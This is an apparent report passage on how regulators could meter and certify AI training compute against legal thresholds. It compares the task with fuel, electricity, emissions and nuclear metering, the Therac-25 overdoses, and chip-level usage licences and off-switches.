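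Large clusters will always have some gaps in their records. Erben and colleagues estimate that with 100,000 GPUs, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, which comes to about 1,400 failures over 29 days. Even if each failure erased a full day of records for a server with eight chips, under 0.4 per cent of all chip-hours would be missing. If average utilisation were 40 per cent, those missing hours could hide at most about 1 per cent of the total compute. A developer with far larger gaps would need some other explanation. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept aggregate figures, because logs for each GPU would be unwieldy. Those figures should include the number of missing chip-hours, since average utilisation alone does not reveal them.

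### An error budget

An inspector who certifies a total has to combine these errors into one figure. JCGM expresses each error as a standard uncertainty, the standard deviation of the values the quantity could reasonably have. If the uncertainties are independent, the inspector combines them by adding their squares and taking the square root of the sum.

When the inspector knows only that an error lies between −a and +a, JCGM treats every value in that range as equally likely, which gives a standard uncertainty of a/√3. For the usual utilisation range of 20 to 60 per cent, the standard uncertainty is 11.5 percentage points, or 29 per cent of the midpoint. A total estimated from the midpoint has the same 29 per cent uncertainty.

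The table gives a budget for the 10,000-chip cluster with sampling meters. The figures are assumptions chosen to show the method.

| Source of error | Assumption | Standard uncertainty of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 5% on each chip | 0.05% |
| Sampling | one random sample per second | 0.08% |
| Shared error after calibration | test on 100 chips, plus doubt about the reference | 1.0% |
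| Drift after correction | at most 1% either way | 0.58% |
| All four combined | | 1.2% |

The two errors that the chips share account for nearly all of the combined uncertainty. To get a range that very probably contains the true value, the inspector multiplies the combined uncertainty by a coverage factor, usually between 2 and 3. A factor of 2 gives about 95 per cent probability if the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The range here is 2.3 per cent either way.

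Missing hours need separate treatment because the a/√3 rule suits an error that nobody controls, and a developer might be able to choose which hours go missing. Adding the full 2.5 per cent on the upper side is safer. A metered total of 9.0 × 10^24 could then be as high as 9.4 × 10^24, which is still below the European threshold of 10^25. A total of 9.6 × 10^24 could be as high as 10.1 × 10^24, so the inspector could not certify it as below the threshold. If the records were not missing 1 per cent of hours, the upper end would be 9.8 × 10^24 and the inspector could certify the total.

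### Decisions near a threshold

A regulator could ignore the uncertainty and compare the reading directly with the threshold. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the intergovernmental International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), calls this rule simple acceptance and also covers alternatives. Simple acceptance works well when most values are far from the threshold, but for a reading right at the threshold, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50 per cent.

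The alternative is a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the reading at which the authority acts. OIML's example is a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2 per cent. To be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver has exceeded a limit of 100 km/h, the police need a reading of at least 107 km/h. A compute meter with the same relative uncertainty would have to read about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP for a regulator to be equally sure that a model's training compute exceeded 10^25.

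A guard band below the limit protects the public, rather than the developer, from measurement error. Using a meter with 2 per cent uncertainty, an inspector who wanted to be 99.9 per cent sure that a model was under the threshold could certify only totals up to about 9.4 × 10^24 operations.

For a given meter, reducing false accusations increases missed violations. OIML gives the example of a factory where 90 of every 100 resistors meet the specification. An inspection that sets its acceptance limits slightly inside the specification, leaving a small guard band, accepts only one of the ten bad resistors. But it also rejects seven good ones, so nearly half of the 16 rejected resistors are good. Mistakes are rarer when few items are close to the limit. AI regulators probably cannot count on that, because a legal threshold gives developers a reason to plan runs that finish just below it.

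A developer wrongly accused of failing to notify could face a fine and a damaged reputation, while a mistaken request for records does much less harm. This favours deciding in two stages. OIML describes a laboratory that screens for nandrolone, a steroid that farmers may not use to promote growth. The legal limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre. The laboratory treats a sample as suspect from 2.37, when it is 95 per cent sure of a breach, and then runs a confirmation test. With a 2 per cent compute meter, a regulator could likewise ask for an explanation when the measured total reaches about 1.03 × 10^25 and consider penalties only when it reaches 1.07 × 10^25.

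### Small discrepancies that persist

A developer might also understate its compute by a small amount every day, so that no single day looks suspicious. If it files daily declarations, an inspector can compare each one with the meter. Suppose the daily difference varies randomly by about 2 per cent and the developer understates its work by 1 per cent. On any one day, the understatement is too small to distinguish from random variation. Over 30 days, it adds up to 30 per cent of a day's work, while the random differences add up to only about 11 per cent, because their total grows with the square root of the number of days.

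If a verifier tests each day separately with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, an honest developer has a 79 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over 30 independent days. A sequential test avoids this problem because the verifier keeps a running score and sets the limits for the whole series in advance.

The classic version is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares two hypotheses, here that the true discrepancy is zero and that it is 1 per cent. If the meter exceeds the declaration by d per cent on a given day, the day's score is

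(1 / 2²) × (d − ½)

where 1 is the suspected discrepancy, 2 is the daily random variation and ½ is the midpoint between the hypotheses. Days with a discrepancy above half a per cent raise the running score, and the others lower it. To limit false accusations to 0.1 per cent and missed violations to 5 per cent, the inspector raises an alarm when the score reaches 6.9 and clears the developer when it falls to −3.0.

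The test takes about 51 days on average to catch a constant 1 per cent understatement and about 24 to clear an honest developer, according to Wald's approximations. A test of fixed length with the same error rates would take about 90 days. But a developer could wait to be cleared and then start to cheat. A related method, the cumulative-sum test, never clears the developer, so monitoring continues. It resets the score to zero whenever the score would turn negative, so a long honest period does not mask a later violation.

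Neither test can distinguish a lie from a badly calibrated meter. If all the meters read 1 per cent high, an honest developer will eventually trigger the alarm, and more data will make the false result look more certain. In the cluster above, the shared error after calibration has a standard uncertainty of 1 per cent, so it would be unreasonable for an inspector to look for a 1 per cent discrepancy, but they could look for 3 per cent with more confidence. Errors that persist from day to day also make false alarms more frequent than the formula predicts.

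### The European margin of 30 per cent

The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A declared total D is then compatible with a true total anywhere from 0.7D to 1.3D. The upper end passes 10^25 when

D > 10^25 / 1.3 ≈ 7.7 × 10^24

A provider that declares 8.0 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25 without exceeding its margin of error. A declaration as high as about 1.43 × 10^25 is also consistent with a true total below 10^25. For declarations between 8.0 × 10^24 and about 1.43 × 10^25, the declared total alone cannot show whether the model is above or below the 10^25 threshold.

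Under the guidelines, the provider does not have to add the margin to its estimate before comparing it with the threshold. This is simple acceptance, with the provider doing the measuring. A model with a true total of almost 1.3 × 10^25 could stay below the threshold on paper through honest error. Deliberately choosing the lowest defensible estimate would fail the "best judgement" test, but an official would struggle to prove that a provider had done so. The guidelines also do not state how likely the error is to stay within the 30 per cent margin. JCGM requires any such range to be reported with its coverage factor, because a margin that holds 95 per cent of the time is much weaker evidence than one that always holds.

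A meter's usefulness depends on its uncertainty. The table shows which metered totals would be inconclusive, assuming complete records and normally distributed errors. The last row treats the Commission's 30 per cent as a range with a coverage factor of 2.

| Standard uncertainty of the total | Undecided at 95% certainty (× 10^24) | Undecided at 99.9% certainty (× 10^24) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.8 to 10.2 | 9.7 to 10.3 |
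| 2% | 9.7 to 10.3 | 9.4 to 10.7 |
| 5% | 9.2 to 10.9 | 8.7 to 11.8 |
| 15% | 8.0 to 13.3 | 6.8 to 18.6 |

A meter with a standard uncertainty of 2 per cent would settle most of the cases that the 30 per cent margin leaves open, and even one with 5 per cent would be a large improvement. The models that the 2 per cent meter left unsettled would be within a few per cent of the threshold. Training compute is only a rough proxy for capability, so which side they fall on matters little for the law's purpose. This suggests that regulators do not need the best accuracy that engineers could achieve.

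The instruments that check the meters would have to be more accurate than the meters. OIML cites one rule from legal metrology that limits the range of uncertainty in the check to a third of the error the law permits. If regulators allowed chip meters an error of 3 per cent, they would need to test them to within 1 per cent.

The Commission could also use meters to settle a model's status without accusing the provider of dishonesty. Suppose a provider declares 8.0 × 10^24 and a meter with a 2 per cent error shows 10.4 × 10^24. The declaration is just within the allowed margin, so it may have been an honest estimate. But the reading implies a probability of about 97 per cent that the total is above the threshold, so the Commission could ask the provider to notify. The Commission justifies the margin by saying that precise figures are hard to get, for example before training ends. That reason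 is much weaker once a meter has recorded a completed run, so a final declaration could carry a margin of a few per cent.

This assumes that the meter and the law count the same operations. JCGM lists an incomplete definition of the quantity among the sources of uncertainty, and for training compute it can be the largest. In the earlier example of full recomputation, even a perfect meter would put the model on the wrong side of the threshold.

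## How industrial totals are metered and certified

Industries where people pay bills, taxes or penalties based on a running total routinely use calibration tests, error limits and rules for hours with missing data. Many of their meters are covered by legal metrology, the law of measuring instruments used in trade and public protection. It regulates how manufacturers design a meter and how owners install, adjust and repair it, so that an inspector can trust a total without watching the whole measurement.

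### Fuel and gas

Custody transfer is the handover of a measured quantity of fuel from one party to another, for example when a road tanker unloads at a filling station. OIML's *Dynamic measuring systems for liquids other than water* (2019) is the model regulation for the equipment that measures the fuel, and it also covers equipment for milk, beer and wine. OIML's member states are meant to adopt it as far as possible.

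The total comes from a chain of devices:

1. The flowing liquid acts on a sensor, for example by turning a small turbine.
2. A transducer converts the sensor's signal into electrical pulses, each representing a fixed small volume.
3. A calculator adds up the pulses. It may also correct for known effects of flow rate or viscosity on the sensor.
4. A conversion device uses a thermometer reading to work out what volume the liquid would have at a standard temperature, such as 15 °C.
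5. A display shows the total, and a printer or memory may keep a copy.

If each pulse represents a hundredth of a litre, a million pulses make 10,000 litres. Petrol expands by about 0.1 per cent per degree, so 10,000 litres delivered at 25 °C would occupy about 9,900 litres at 15 °C. The temperature conversion changes the total by 1 per cent, twice the error that OIML allows for the whole system.

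| Accuracy class | Typical use | Limit for the whole system | Limit for the meter alone | Limit for the conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | pipelines | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | petrol pumps, road tankers, aircraft fuelling | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 1.0 | liquefied petroleum gas pumps | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | liquefied natural gas | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The whole system is allowed a larger error than the meter alone because pumps, pipes and hoses add errors of their own. Under the regulation, the smallest permitted system includes the meter, the pipework and a transfer point, where the liquid legally counts as delivered. The pipework must not let anyone bypass the meter or divert liquid that the meter has already measured. The meter would count air bubbles as fuel, so where air can get in, a separator must remove them before they reach the meter. Any remaining air may change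 the reading by at most 0.5 per cent for petrol and other thin liquids.

When several meters measure one delivery, OIML treats them as a single measuring system. If regulators did the same for a training cluster, its thousands of chip meters would count as one system, with one error limit for the total.

Before selling a new design, the manufacturer submits a specimen for type approval. The approval body tests its accuracy across the conditions it will work in and exposes the electronics to disturbances such as voltage dips and radio interference. The certificate specifies the operating conditions, including the liquids the system may measure, and identifies any legally relevant software. If the manufacturer later changes the design, it must tell the approval body, which decides whether to repeat any tests.

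Inspectors then verify each system where it is installed by comparing it with a reference. On a pipeline this can be a pipe prover, a length of pipe in which the liquid pushes a ball or piston between two detectors, with an accurately known volume between them. If that volume is 1,000 litres and the meter gives 99,800 pulses instead of 100,000, the meter reads 0.2 per cent low. A technician can adjust the meter, but only to bring the error as close to zero as possible, so a seller may not set a pump to an error just inside the legal limit. The software may not correct for drift that the manufacturer merely expects. National authorities decide when to verify the system again.

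Seals protect any part that someone could alter to affect the meter's accuracy. A seal must show any tampering, but it doesn't have to be unbreakable. If a technician can change settings electronically, the system must log each change with a counter, the date, the setting's name and its new value. The latest entry must normally remain available for at least two years. Equipment used for direct sales to the public needs a mechanical seal even if it has a password.

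The electronics also check for lost pulses throughout a delivery. If a petrol pump detects a serious fault that it cannot correct or isolate, it has to stop the flow. On a pipeline that operators cannot easily stop, an alarm sounds instead, and the system must label any volume estimated during the fault as an estimate.

Gas suppliers often charge for energy instead of volume, which adds another conversion. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/706* (2026), which member states must apply from 10 October 2028, sets separate error limits for each stage. In normal operation, the device that converts the gas to a standard volume may be out by up to 1 per cent. The device that measures the gas's heat content may be out by up to 0.5 or 1.0 per cent, depending on its class, and the final calculation by up to 0.05 per cent. If the gas meter itself is also out by 1 per cent, the combined error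 can reach about 3 per cent if all the errors are in the same direction. A compute meter that inferred operations from electrical energy would face the same difficulty, because it would need an accurate figure for operations per joule as well as an accurate energy reading.

Under the directive, these conversion and heat-content devices also "shall not exploit the [maximum permissible errors] or systematically favour any party". A device that always read 0.9 per cent low would therefore break the rule even if the maximum permissible error were 1 per cent. An inspector can test an instrument for such a bias far more easily than an official can test a provider's "best judgement" of its compute.

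### Electricity meters

An electronic electricity meter repeatedly measures voltage and current, multiplies them to get power, and adds up the energy over time. The European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU* (2014), usually called the Measuring Instruments Directive, sorts these meters into three accuracy classes. At ordinary loads and temperatures between 5 and 30 °C, the largest permitted errors are 3.5 per cent for class A, 2 per cent for class B and 0.7 per cent for class C. The limits are looser in very hot or cold conditions.

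European Union member states choose which kinds of measuring instrument to put under legal control. For those kinds, the EU expects people to use only instruments that meet its common requirements. An independent organisation, the notified body, examines the meter's design, then either tests the finished meters or approves the manufacturer's production quality system. Alternatively, a manufacturer can have the body approve the design together with a quality system that covers the whole process. Member states are responsible for inspecting meters once they are in use.

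The directive's sealing rules resemble those for fuel. The manufacturer must make it possible to secure the parts that affect accuracy, and any interference must leave evidence. The meter must not let anyone reset its running total while it is in use. The 2026 amendment allows customers to read the result on a remote display instead of on the meter, provided the result is traceable to the controlled instrument and its security measures still reveal tampering. Chip meters would need a similar rule, since an inspector would probably read ten thousand of them over a network.

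These rules cover meters for homes, businesses and light industry. They may not cover the supply to a very large data centre, so a regulator should not assume that the site's main meter has the same approval as a household meter.

### Approved meters that misread

Certified electricity meters can be badly wrong. In a study publicised in 2017, Frank Leferink, Cees Keyer and their team at the University of Twente in the Netherlands connected nine electronic meters, made between 2004 and 2014, to heaters, energy-saving bulbs, LED bulbs and dimmers. They compared each meter's reading with the energy the appliances actually used. Five of the nine read much too high, by 582 per cent in the worst case, and two read about 30 per cent too low.

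The largest errors came from dimmers combined with energy-saving and LED bulbs. These draw current in short, steep pulses, while older appliances such as heaters draw it in a smooth wave. The researchers dismantled the meters and found that those with high readings used a Rogowski coil, a sensor that responds to how fast the current changes, while those with low readings used a Hall sensor. *Runaway energy meters due to conducted electromagnetic interference*, a related laboratory paper, reports errors of −46 per cent and more than +250 per cent in three-phase meters.

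Customers who distrusted their meter could have an accredited company test it, but the standard test did not account for appliances that distort the current. A faulty meter could therefore pass again, and the customer would have to pay for the test. The Twente researchers advised people to complain to their energy supplier instead.

Dutch grid operators replied that the laboratory loads were not typical of homes. A later study, *Sensitivity of static energy meter reading errors to changes in non-sinusoidal load*, partly supports this objection. Adjusting a dimmer and the electrical impedance produced readings from almost zero to five times the energy used, but the study acknowledges that households might not often have such combinations of appliances. The objection is weaker against *Faulty Readings of Static Energy Meters Caused by Conducted Electromagnetic Interference* (ten Have, Hartman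 and colleagues, 2019), which found large errors using only an off-the-shelf water pump, including when it ran on a standard mains supply. These experiments don't show how many households received a wrong bill, but they do show that certification did not guarantee accuracy for loads that the standard test left out.

Chip meters could fail in the same way, because a training cluster's current changes abruptly as the cluster alternates rapidly between heavy computation and waiting. If an approval body tested power sensors only on steady loads, every sensor of the same design could share an error that the tests would miss. The body would need to test meters on real training runs and repeat the tests when new chips or number formats change the load.

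### Power-station emissions

Large American power stations have to report their emissions of sulphur dioxide and other pollutants under Part 75 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Instruments in the chimney measure the concentration of the gas and the volume flowing past. For sulphur dioxide, the operator calculates each hour's emissions as

pounds per hour = 1.66 × 10^-7 × concentration × flow

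with the concentration in parts per million (ppm) and the flow in standard cubic feet per hour. At 500 ppm and 60 million cubic feet per hour, the station emits 4,980 pounds in an hour, or about 2.5 short tons. Adding up 8,000 such hours gives an annual total of about 19,900 tons.

Operators check the concentration monitors every day with gases of known composition. Once or twice a year they arrange a relative accuracy test audit, in which testers compare the monitor with separate reference measurements over at least nine runs. Under the main standard, the error must be no more than 10 per cent, including a statistical margin. If the audit shows that the monitor tends to read low, the operator must multiply later readings by a correction factor above one. There is no matching reduction for a monitor that reads high, so the operator has good reason to repair either fault.

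eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, part of the online edition of the federal code, requires the operator to supply a substitute value for any hour in which a unit burns fuel without a valid reading. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* makes these values harsher for the operator as the monitor's availability falls. Availability is roughly the share of the past year's operating hours with valid data.

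Suppose a monitor fails for ten hours. It read 480 ppm just before the failure and 520 ppm just after. Over the previous 720 valid hours, the 95th percentile was 650 ppm and the highest reading was 800 ppm. The highest concentration the unit could produce is 2,000 ppm.

| Monitor availability | Substitute for each missing hour | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | average of the hours before and after | 500 ppm |
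| 90% to below 95% | 95th percentile or that average, whichever is higher | 650 ppm |
| 80% to below 90% | highest reading in the previous 720 valid hours | 800 ppm |
| below 80% | maximum potential concentration | 2,000 ppm |

The substitute values are also stricter for longer outages. Even with availability above 95 per cent, an operator whose monitor is down for more than 24 hours must use the 90th percentile if it is higher than the average. In the two lowest availability bands, an operator that can prove its pollution controls were working properly during the gap can use a value based on controlled emissions instead of the strictest one.

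Under the federal acid rain programme, a station must hold an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emits. If it has too few, it pays a fixed penalty for each excess ton and loses allowances from a later year. The penalty was originally $2,000 per ton and has risen with inflation. High substitute values for missing readings therefore cost the operator money, even if nobody proves that the operator caused the gap.

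AI regulators could adapt this scale, but they would need to make the first step stricter, because filling a gap with the average would leave out any extra work the chips did by running at their theoretical peak.

Using the peak for every missing hour would be safer, but it could push an honest developer with unreliable equipment over the threshold. Suppose a cluster averages 40 per cent utilisation and could do 100 units of computation at its peak over the whole run. If a quarter of the hours were missing, the certified total would be 30 + 25 = 55 units, over a third more than the 40 units obtained by using the average for the missing hours. As with the pollution controls, a regulator could allow a lower value when separate evidence, such as power records, shows that the chips were idle.

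### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. States declare their facilities and the material in them, and inspectors compare these declarations with their own measurements. Inspectors also leave sealed instruments running between visits.

At a research reactor, an unattended monitor can measure the flow of cooling water and how much the reactor heats it. The reactor's thermal power is

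power = mass of water per second × heat capacity of water × temperature rise

Water that flows through a reactor at 1,000 kilograms per second and warms by 6 °C carries away about 25 megawatts. A reactor running at that power for a year produces 9,125 megawatt-days of heat. If it is fuelled with natural uranium, it makes very roughly a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, so it could make 8 or 9 kilograms in that year. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms as the approximate quantity from which a state could make a nuclear weapon. If the state had declared that the reactor ran at half power, the monitor would reveal the difference.

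The heat reading puts an upper limit on how much plutonium the reactor could have made, but does not show where the plutonium is. The declaration identifies the fuel that should contain it, which inspectors can then count and measure. Similarly, a meter reading of 10^25 operations would not show which model they produced, but a declaration would name a model that an inspector could examine.

Enrichment plants use centrifuges to raise the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, in uranium hexafluoride gas. An online enrichment monitor measures this proportion, called the enrichment, as the gas passes through a pipe. A detector outside the pipe counts the gamma rays characteristic of uranium-235, and the monitor compares that count with the amount of gas in the pipe, which it works out from pressure and temperature readings. The IAEA began using such a monitor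 at Iran's Natanz plant in January 2016, when a nuclear agreement limited Iran to 3.67 per cent enrichment.

A plant could show the correct enrichment in that pipe while sending some uranium elsewhere. Inspectors therefore also check a material balance. The uranium entering the plant must equal the sum of the product, the waste and any change in the stock inside. If a plant receives 100 tonnes, ships 10 as product and 88 as waste, and declares no change in stock, the operator has to explain the missing 2 tonnes.

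At some fuel factories, operators enter their records in an electronic mailbox before they know whether inspectors will visit. Once entered, the records are locked, so operators can't adjust them to fit what the inspectors decide to measure. AI developers could similarly file a list of their computing jobs each day, before a regulator chooses which hours to examine.

Nuclear safeguards also show the limits of rules for missing data. A substitute value can penalise an operator for a gap, but inspectors cannot use it to learn what happened during that time. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the nuclear agreement. The agency later said it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production of centrifuges and could not restore it.

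### Comparing these systems with AI chips

These four fields rely on much the same elements, though not every field has all of them. Training compute has only some.

| Element | Examples in industry | For AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Physical reference | pipe prover, calibration gas | A calculation with a known number of operations could serve, but no law specifies one. |
| Approved design | type approval of fuel and electricity meters | The Measuring Instruments Directive has no category for compute meters. |
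| Seal | metal seals, logs of changed settings | No compute law requires one on a chip. |
| Independent inspector | metrology officers, IAEA inspectors | The European Commission can demand information, but its guidelines set up no inspection of meters. |
| Rule for gaps | substitute values for emissions | None exists, though a regulator could write one fairly easily. |
| Penalty | fixed charge per excess ton | The EU can fine providers, but not automatically for each missing or excess operation. |

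Most of the missing elements are institutions that a government could set up. OIML's members and the European Union took decades to develop their current rules, but the rules are public and not especially complicated. Several features of computation would still make it harder to certify than fuel.

In a fuel sale, the buyer loses money if the meter reads high and the seller loses money if it reads low, so each has a reason to complain about errors. When a company trains a model on its own chips, there is no other party with a reason to check the reading, and a low total may spare the company legal duties. Power stations are in a similar position when they report emissions, so emissions rules, which resolve doubt against the operator, are a better model for regulators than the even-handed rules for petrol pumps.

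A chip's operations also leave nothing that an inspector can count again, only heat, logs and changes to a model. By contrast, someone can measure the fuel in a tank after a disputed delivery, and inspectors can weigh uranium years after a plant enriched it. Emissions are like chip operations in that nobody can measure them again once the gas has left the chimney, which is why the American rules need such detailed instructions for hours with missing data.

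Fuel normally reaches the buyer through a pipe that an inspector can follow from end to end. A training run, however, may use thousands of chips in several buildings, and the developer may add more halfway through. Sealing every known meter would not reveal a chip that the developer never declared.

The comparison between industrial and compute metering is weakest where purpose matters. A litre of petrol counts the same whether the driver is going to work or on holiday, and a ton of sulphur dioxide counts the same whichever customer used the electricity. But some of the EU's exclusions for training compute depend on what the compute is for, so a meter cannot filter out the excluded compute the way a petrol pump filters out air.

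Fuel taxes sometimes depend on purpose as well. In Britain, farmers pay less tax on diesel for tractors than drivers pay on diesel for cars. A meter cannot measure how the fuel will be used, so suppliers add a red dye to the lower-taxed diesel, and officials check for the dye in the tanks of vehicles on the road. AI regulators would need a similar way to link each counted operation to its use.

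## Stopping a process when a metered limit is reached

Some industrial meters close a valve or switch off a machine when the measured total reaches a set limit. Researchers have proposed a similar cut-off that would halt AI chips after an agreed number of operations.

A cut-off must act on the meter reading available at the time, whereas an inspector certifying a total can wait for the full record, correct for a meter that reads low and ask the developer about gaps. If the reading is wrong, the cut-off can stop permitted work or let forbidden work continue.

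Enforcing current laws doesn't require a cut-off. A developer in the EU or California may train past the threshold as long as it carries out the duties that then apply, so an alarm at, say, 80 per cent of 10^25 operations would be more useful. Cut-offs matter for stricter rules, such as a treaty that bans training above a set total. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four included off-switches, and three included offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless its owner keeps supplying it with new permits.

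### Filling a tanker

A worker filling a road tanker enters the amount wanted, say 10,000 litres, into a batch controller. The controller opens the valve, tracks the flow meter's running total and closes the valve when the total reaches that amount.

The valve needs time to close. If it takes a second to respond and the fuel flows at 20 litres per second, another 20 litres go through after the command. The controller therefore closes the valve partway at 9,950 litres, which cuts the flow to 2 litres per second, and sends the final command at 9,998. If the load still ends at 10,000.3 litres, the controller can send the final command 0.3 litres earlier on the next load. At the slower flow, the last 50 litres take 25 seconds instead of 2.5.

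This correction works for an overrun that is the same every time, but not for random variation in the valve. It also does not fix errors in the meter itself. If the meter reads 1 per cent low, the controller delivers about 10,100 litres and displays 10,000.

### Radiotherapy and the Therac-25

In radiotherapy, a wrong dose reading can kill the patient. Hospitals treat cancer with linear accelerators, which fire a beam of electrons at the patient or at a metal target that converts it into X-rays. Before reaching the patient, the beam passes through an ion chamber, a thin, gas-filled detector. The radiation knocks electrons off the gas molecules, and the machine adds up the resulting charge to measure the dose in monitor units. Hospitals usually calibrate the machine so that one monitor unit delivers one centigray (a unit of absorbed dose) at a reference point.

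Modern machines have three ways to end a treatment. Suppose the plan calls for 200 monitor units and the machine delivers 400 a minute.

- The main dose monitor stops the beam at 200 units, after 30 seconds.
- A second monitor with its own chamber stops it at a slightly higher limit, say 220 units.
- A timer stops it after, say, 36 seconds, whatever the monitors read.

If the main monitor fails, the patient receives 10 per cent too much. If both fail, the patient receives 240 units, or 20 per cent too much, provided the beam is running at its normal rate.

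The Therac-25, a Canadian accelerator from the 1980s, massively overdosed patients when its beam was far outside its normal range. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, describe six known overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. The machine had two ion chambers, one for electrons and one for X-rays, and each could measure only the range expected for its own beam, according to Computing Cases' *System Safety*. The designers had also removed many of the hardware interlocks used on earlier machines and relied on software instead.

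At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the setting to electrons. Because of a software error, the machine kept the current meant for X-rays, about a hundred times stronger than the electron current, with no target in the beam's path. The radiation produced more charge than the ion chamber could collect, so the reading fell far below the true dose. The machine paused and showed 6 monitor units delivered out of 202. Because the display indicated an underdose, the operator pressed a key to continue, and the machine fired again. Investigators later estimated that the patient, who died five months after the accident, had received 16,500 to 25,000 centigray instead of the prescribed 180.

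*The Operator Interface*, an account of the machine's controls, reports that operators could resume a paused treatment in this way up to five times before the machine required a full reset. It quotes a memorandum in which the US Food and Drug Administration found that the program did not warn operators when the chambers were saturated.

A second chamber of the same type would probably have saturated too, and a timer set for a normal treatment would have stopped the beam far too late, because each overdose took less than a second. The machine should have treated a reading outside the chamber's range as a fault, and it needed a separate interlock that blocked the strong beam unless the target was in place.

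A chip meter could fail in the same way. If a power sensor can register at most 500 watts and the chip draws 700, the measured total will be 29 per cent too low, and the chip will do 40 per cent more work than the limit allows before it is cut off. The designer could make the chip halt whenever the sensor reaches the top of its range. The developer should also not be able to restart the chip with a single keystroke.

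### Prepaid electricity

Prepayment electricity meters subtract the electricity a household uses from a balance, and a switch disconnects the supply when the balance reaches zero. In the system common in South Africa and many other countries, the customer tops up the balance by buying a 20-digit code, called a token, from a vendor. The code contains an amount of electricity, encrypted by the vendor's computer for one particular meter. The customer types the code into the meter, which checks that it is valid and unused without needing a connection to the vendor, then adds the kilowatt-hours to the balance.

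Many British meters delay the cut-off by offering a small amount of emergency credit, and some don't disconnect at night or at weekends.

The token system also shows how one design decision can affect every meter at once. The meters recognise old tokens using a 24-bit count of minutes since the start of 1993. The count can hold about 16.8 million minutes, or just under 32 years, so it ran out in November 2024. Utilities had to get customers to enter special codes before then, because a meter without them would accept no new tokens.

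### Usage allowances on chips

James Petrie, a researcher who has published several designs for controls on AI chips, applies much the same idea to accelerators. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits called security blocks in each chip. Each block controls a piece of logic that the chip needs, such as a switch that routes data or a circuit that adds numbers, and keeps its own usage allowance:

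1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero and the block keeps its piece of logic switched off.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorises its use.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation that the block lets through reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block switches the logic off again.

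The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. An attacker who reads this key out of the chip still can't issue licences, because a public key can verify signatures but not create them.

An authority cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet, so Petrie chose a licence that runs out. To stop such a chip, the authority only has to refuse the next licence.

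The circuits would be small. Most of a block is the signature checker, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would then need 4 × 10^8 transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. This estimate is based on published circuit designs and leaves out the work of fitting the blocks into a chip's layout.

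A block that controls a data switch would measure its allowance in packets routed, and the number of packets per floating-point operation (FLOP) depends on the program. To enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the authority would therefore need either a conversion factor, which would have some error, or blocks that control the arithmetic units.

An earlier design would need no new circuits. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes adding the allowance to the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the chip. The licence is a small signed file that names one chip and gives it a number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace its circuits. The owner can request licences by email and carry them to a data centre with no outside connection. The firmware records each licence's number to prevent reuse, and halts the chip when the cycles run out.

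Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. An H100 runs at very roughly 1.7 billion cycles per second, so the licence would last about a week. Clock cycles measure how long the chip runs, whether it is calculating or waiting. Petrie considers this good enough because the design only has to switch chips on or off. Counting cycles is a crude way to limit operations, because the authority would have to assume that the chip performed its theoretical maximum in every cycle. A chip at 40 per cent utilisation would then stop after only 40 per cent of the permitted work.

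In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a cap stated in FLOP. The chip or a secure module added to it would count operations and halt a training run that was about to exceed its authorised total. An international body would set the caps and certify the hardware. The cap would be combined with offline licences, so that a chip at its limit would need outside approval to continue. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that firmware licences will be possible within a year but easy to tamper with, and that tamper-proof caps will need several years of research.

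All these designs let the chip enforce the limit between renewals without contacting anyone. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for governing AI agents, describes this as a slow loop, in which people decide on and sign licences, and a fast loop, in which the hardware counts usage and stops the process at the limit. The limit has to be in a unit the hardware can count, such as FLOP, tokens or running time.

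Chips could also slow down before they stop. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 running a language model and restricted parts of its memory system. Cutting one resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 per cent, and the new speed settled within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond. The most effective restriction depended on the task. Shrinking the cache (the fast memory on the chip) greatly slowed prompt reading but barely affected answer writing, while slowing the cache had the opposite effect. They did not test training, which is more like prompt reading because it also processes many tokens at once.

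### What engineers have built

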